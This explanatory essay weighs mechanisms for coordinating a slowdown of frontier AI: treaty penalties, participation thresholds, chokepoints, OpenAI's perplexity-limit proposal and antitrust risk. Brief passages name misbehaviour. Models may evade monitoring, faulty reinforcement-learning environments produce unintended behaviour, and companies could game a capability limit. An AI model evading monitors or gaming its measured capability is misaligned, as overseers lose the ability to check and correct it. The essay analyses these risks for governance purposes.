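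The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, so a CFC factory in a non-member country lost more customers each time another country joined. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances it bans. The treaty also succeeded because chemical companies found substitutes, a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs, and the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did.

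The economist William Nordhaus tested a similar penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015), a model of 15 regions. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no coalition that cut emissions substantially was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed about 5% to achieve most of the possible benefit, and at $100 even 10%, the highest tariff in the model, wasn't enough. As in the ten-firm example, the penalty has to grow with the cost of complying. Members have little reason to drop the tariff because it can benefit the countries that charge it, though Nordhaus left out retaliation.

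Both penalties work only if customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border. Breaching the Montreal Protocol also leaves traces in the air, unlike copying a model's weights. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and air samples helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

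Advanced chips do have to cross borders. Anthropic argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so export controls also hamper developers beyond the reach of American law. But the controls can only slow the training of new models, not remove weights that are already public. They also give a Chinese developer no reason to accept a safety limit, because accepting one wouldn't lift the controls, whereas a country can escape Nordhaus's tariff by joining the agreement.

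### Duties that start when enough actors have joined

A minimum-participation rule keeps early signatories from having to restrain themselves alone. Suppose the duties in the ten-firm example, without leakage, apply only while at least seven firms have signed. Each of the seven then nets 7 − 3.5 = 3.5, compared with 0.5 in the coalition of four. If one leaves, the duties lapse and everyone gets 0. But while all seven stay, the three firms outside get 7 each, so every firm would rather be one of those three. If a member did leave, the remaining six would also be tempted to change the rule, because they could still get 2.5 each by continuing.

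The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the danger of making the conditions for a treaty to take effect too strict. It opened for signature in 1996 and takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States, China and India are among those that haven't, so thirty years later it still isn't in force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a less strict condition. It required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together produced 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, which produced about 36%, pulled out, and the treaty then couldn't take effect without Russia, which produced 17%. Russia ratified it in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

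Anthropic has set a similar condition for pausing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as expecting that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The condition means Anthropic would not have to stop alone, but it also lets any leading developer prevent the pause by refusing. Felstead points out that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause drew tens of thousands of signatures but led no lab to pause, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

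Open weights make it harder to decide which developers an agreement must cover. It can name the ten that matter today, but an eleventh can build on a model that one of them has published. The agreement could let signatories' duties lapse when an outsider catches up, much as some safety frameworks let companies relax their safeguards after a rival's release. That would protect signatories' sales, but not the people the agreement is meant to protect.

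### Extending an agreement to a whole sector

About one French worker in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover about 98% of employees, according to the OECD. This is mainly because the government can extend an agreement between unions and employers' associations to every employer in the sector. Coverage averages about a third across the OECD and is about 12% in the United States.

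In 2012, an association of four large French film companies, including Gaumont and Pathé, signed an agreement with most of the unions on film crews' pay. Independent producers refused to sign because they expected it to make low-budget films unaffordable. The labour ministry extended it to them anyway in 2013, and the independents' associations signed that autumn after winning lower rates for cheaper films.

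The independents' fear was reasonable. Alexander Hijzen and Pedro Martins studied Portugal, where a new government abruptly stopped extending agreements in 2011. They compared agreements signed shortly before and after the date when extension became unlikely, and found that extensions had reduced employment growth, mostly in firms outside the employers' associations. Large companies can therefore use extension to impose costs on smaller rivals that had no say in the terms. Some countries limit this by requiring the original signatories to employ a certain share of the sector's workers.

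American unions have no close equivalent, because they bargain employer by employer. Congress tried something like extension for coal in 1935. If companies producing two-thirds of the coal agreed on maximum hours with unions representing most miners, those hours bound every other mine. A similar rule applied to wages in each district. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), partly because it let private parties make rules for their competitors. A state can still set minimum terms itself. For example, a California council created in 2023 can raise pay at large fast-food chains whether or not their workers have a union.

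In a country with extension, a producer with a cast and crew couldn't avoid a sector-wide rule on Synthetics by not signing. But extension works through employment, so it can't cover someone who makes a film alone with a downloaded model. It can't cover a foreign studio either, even if that studio's films compete with domestic ones.

### Rules at points outsiders must pass

Film producers who have not signed an agreement still need distributors, who normally require insurance against claims that a film copied someone's work or used their likeness. The insurer can ask how the producer made the characters. App stores, cloud providers, payment companies and public buyers can also set conditions for doing business with them. Valve, which runs Steam, the largest PC game store, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024, whether or not they have a union contract.

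Payment companies can force changes quickly. In December 2020, after *The New York Times* reported that the pornography site Pornhub carried videos of rape and child abuse, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there. Within days, the site took down all videos from unverified users, which made up most of its roughly 13 million videos.

These controls affect commercial users because those users need customers and reach them through only a few companies. Private users don't need those companies. After Civitai banned certain models, for example, private users moved thousands of them to a site where downloads were free.

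The effect can still be large. Suppose that ten paid apps for undressing people in photographs have 50,000 users each, and another 5,000 people run such models at home. If payment companies cut off the apps and one in fifty of their users learns to run a model, the number of users falls by 97%, from 505,000 to 15,000. That would prevent most of the harm if every user does about the same amount of it. The same reduction would achieve almost nothing against a biological weapon, because any one of the remaining 15,000 users would be enough to cause the harm.

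The same power can suppress lawful work. In July 2025, the games site Itch.io hid thousands of adult games from its search pages after pressure from payment companies. Many of the games' developers had broken no law, but they had no vote on the rules and no court to appeal to.

### Using the delay

Giving defenders a dangerous capability before open models match it doesn't require outsiders to cooperate.

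In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. When Anthropic announced the programme, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Mozilla moved faster and used a single Firefox release that month to fix 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla has a paid security team and updates most users' browsers automatically, whereas volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software.

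The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. If defenders fixed 50 of 10,000 known flaws a day, they would fix 7,150 in the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. At 70 a day, they would fix them all. Paying more people to write and install fixes can therefore shorten the time that signatories need to withhold a model. We can't tell from these counts how many attacks the programme prevented, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found.

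This design works better than the others when models can be copied freely, but only where a defence exists. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to test and manufacture. Early access to a video model wouldn't protect a performer from losing work to it.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while companies keep building better AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI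 can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Every company able to exceed the limit would have to join. OpenAI argues that rules have to be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

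OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

Perplexity = e^loss, where loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that came next, and n is the number of fragments. A model that always gives the correct fragment a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity for every company's models. The week before, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity together with other measurements.

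Four days after the essay, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. The most basic is that loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

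The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

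Kaplan's other objections are that a company could easily make its loss look worse, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

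*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve an imperfect standard once they had one.

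Publishing the evidence behind an audit may help developers outside an agreement. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans for evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. This could let signatories check each other's claims without publishing research that outsiders could use.

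### If an open developer doesn't join

If all the leading companies stopped at today's level, open developers who were six months behind and kept up their pace would reach the limit in six months and then pass it. The signatories would then have to choose between letting outsiders lead and lifting the limit before meeting its safety conditions. OpenAI's proposal includes no penalty that might deter outsiders from passing the limit.

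Outsiders might slow down, since they would have no better model to learn from. Anthropic believes distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. But signatories could keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods in pretraining. Larsen and colleagues, who warn that outsiders could steal or otherwise learn of these discoveries and speed up, would limit research on pretraining methods as well as the models themselves.

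Reinforcement learning gives both signatories and open developers a way around the perplexity limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Either group could do this without approaching the limit.

Open weights make perplexity easier to measure. If a developer publishes a model as it was before reinforcement learning, anyone can calculate its perplexity on a shared set of texts. But by then people already have copies of the model, so the result can only justify penalizing the developer.

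Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation instead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five elements for a law, including outside audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also supports three chip bills intended to restrain China. A law would bind American companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and chip controls would probably slow Chinese companies.

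### Collusion and entrenchment

An agreement among competitors to slow down also looks a lot like a cartel. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. They argue that this would make paid AI subscriptions worth less, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements. It doesn't accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law, and two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

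Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge in court. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. A formal pact to stop development could be illegal whatever its purpose, because courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without weighing the benefits. Notices, checks and penalties make a pact more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that it exists. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that labs could adopt individually, which is the legally safest version but leaves each company free to abandon it.

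A safety defence might not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers, and that regulators could issue guidance on safety agreements. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

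Critics also say that limits would protect the leading companies. A common limit would stop them from overtaking each other and could save each of them the cost of trying. Requirements such as outside audits would also burden small companies more than large ones.

Amodei replied in Fortune (2026) that the rules Anthropic has supported exempt less capable models or companies that spend little on training. According to a post defending Anthropic's position, archived by The Code, pacing would also slow only the very best models, hurting the leading companies and helping challengers, including open-weight developers. In July, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights, Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign on. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) quotes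 his response that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

The exemption is a good answer to the objection that such a rule would entrench the leaders, since a challenger could keep growing while the leaders waited. But an open developer six months behind would have no duties under the rule until its models reached the limit, and it could publish the weights of every model it made before then.
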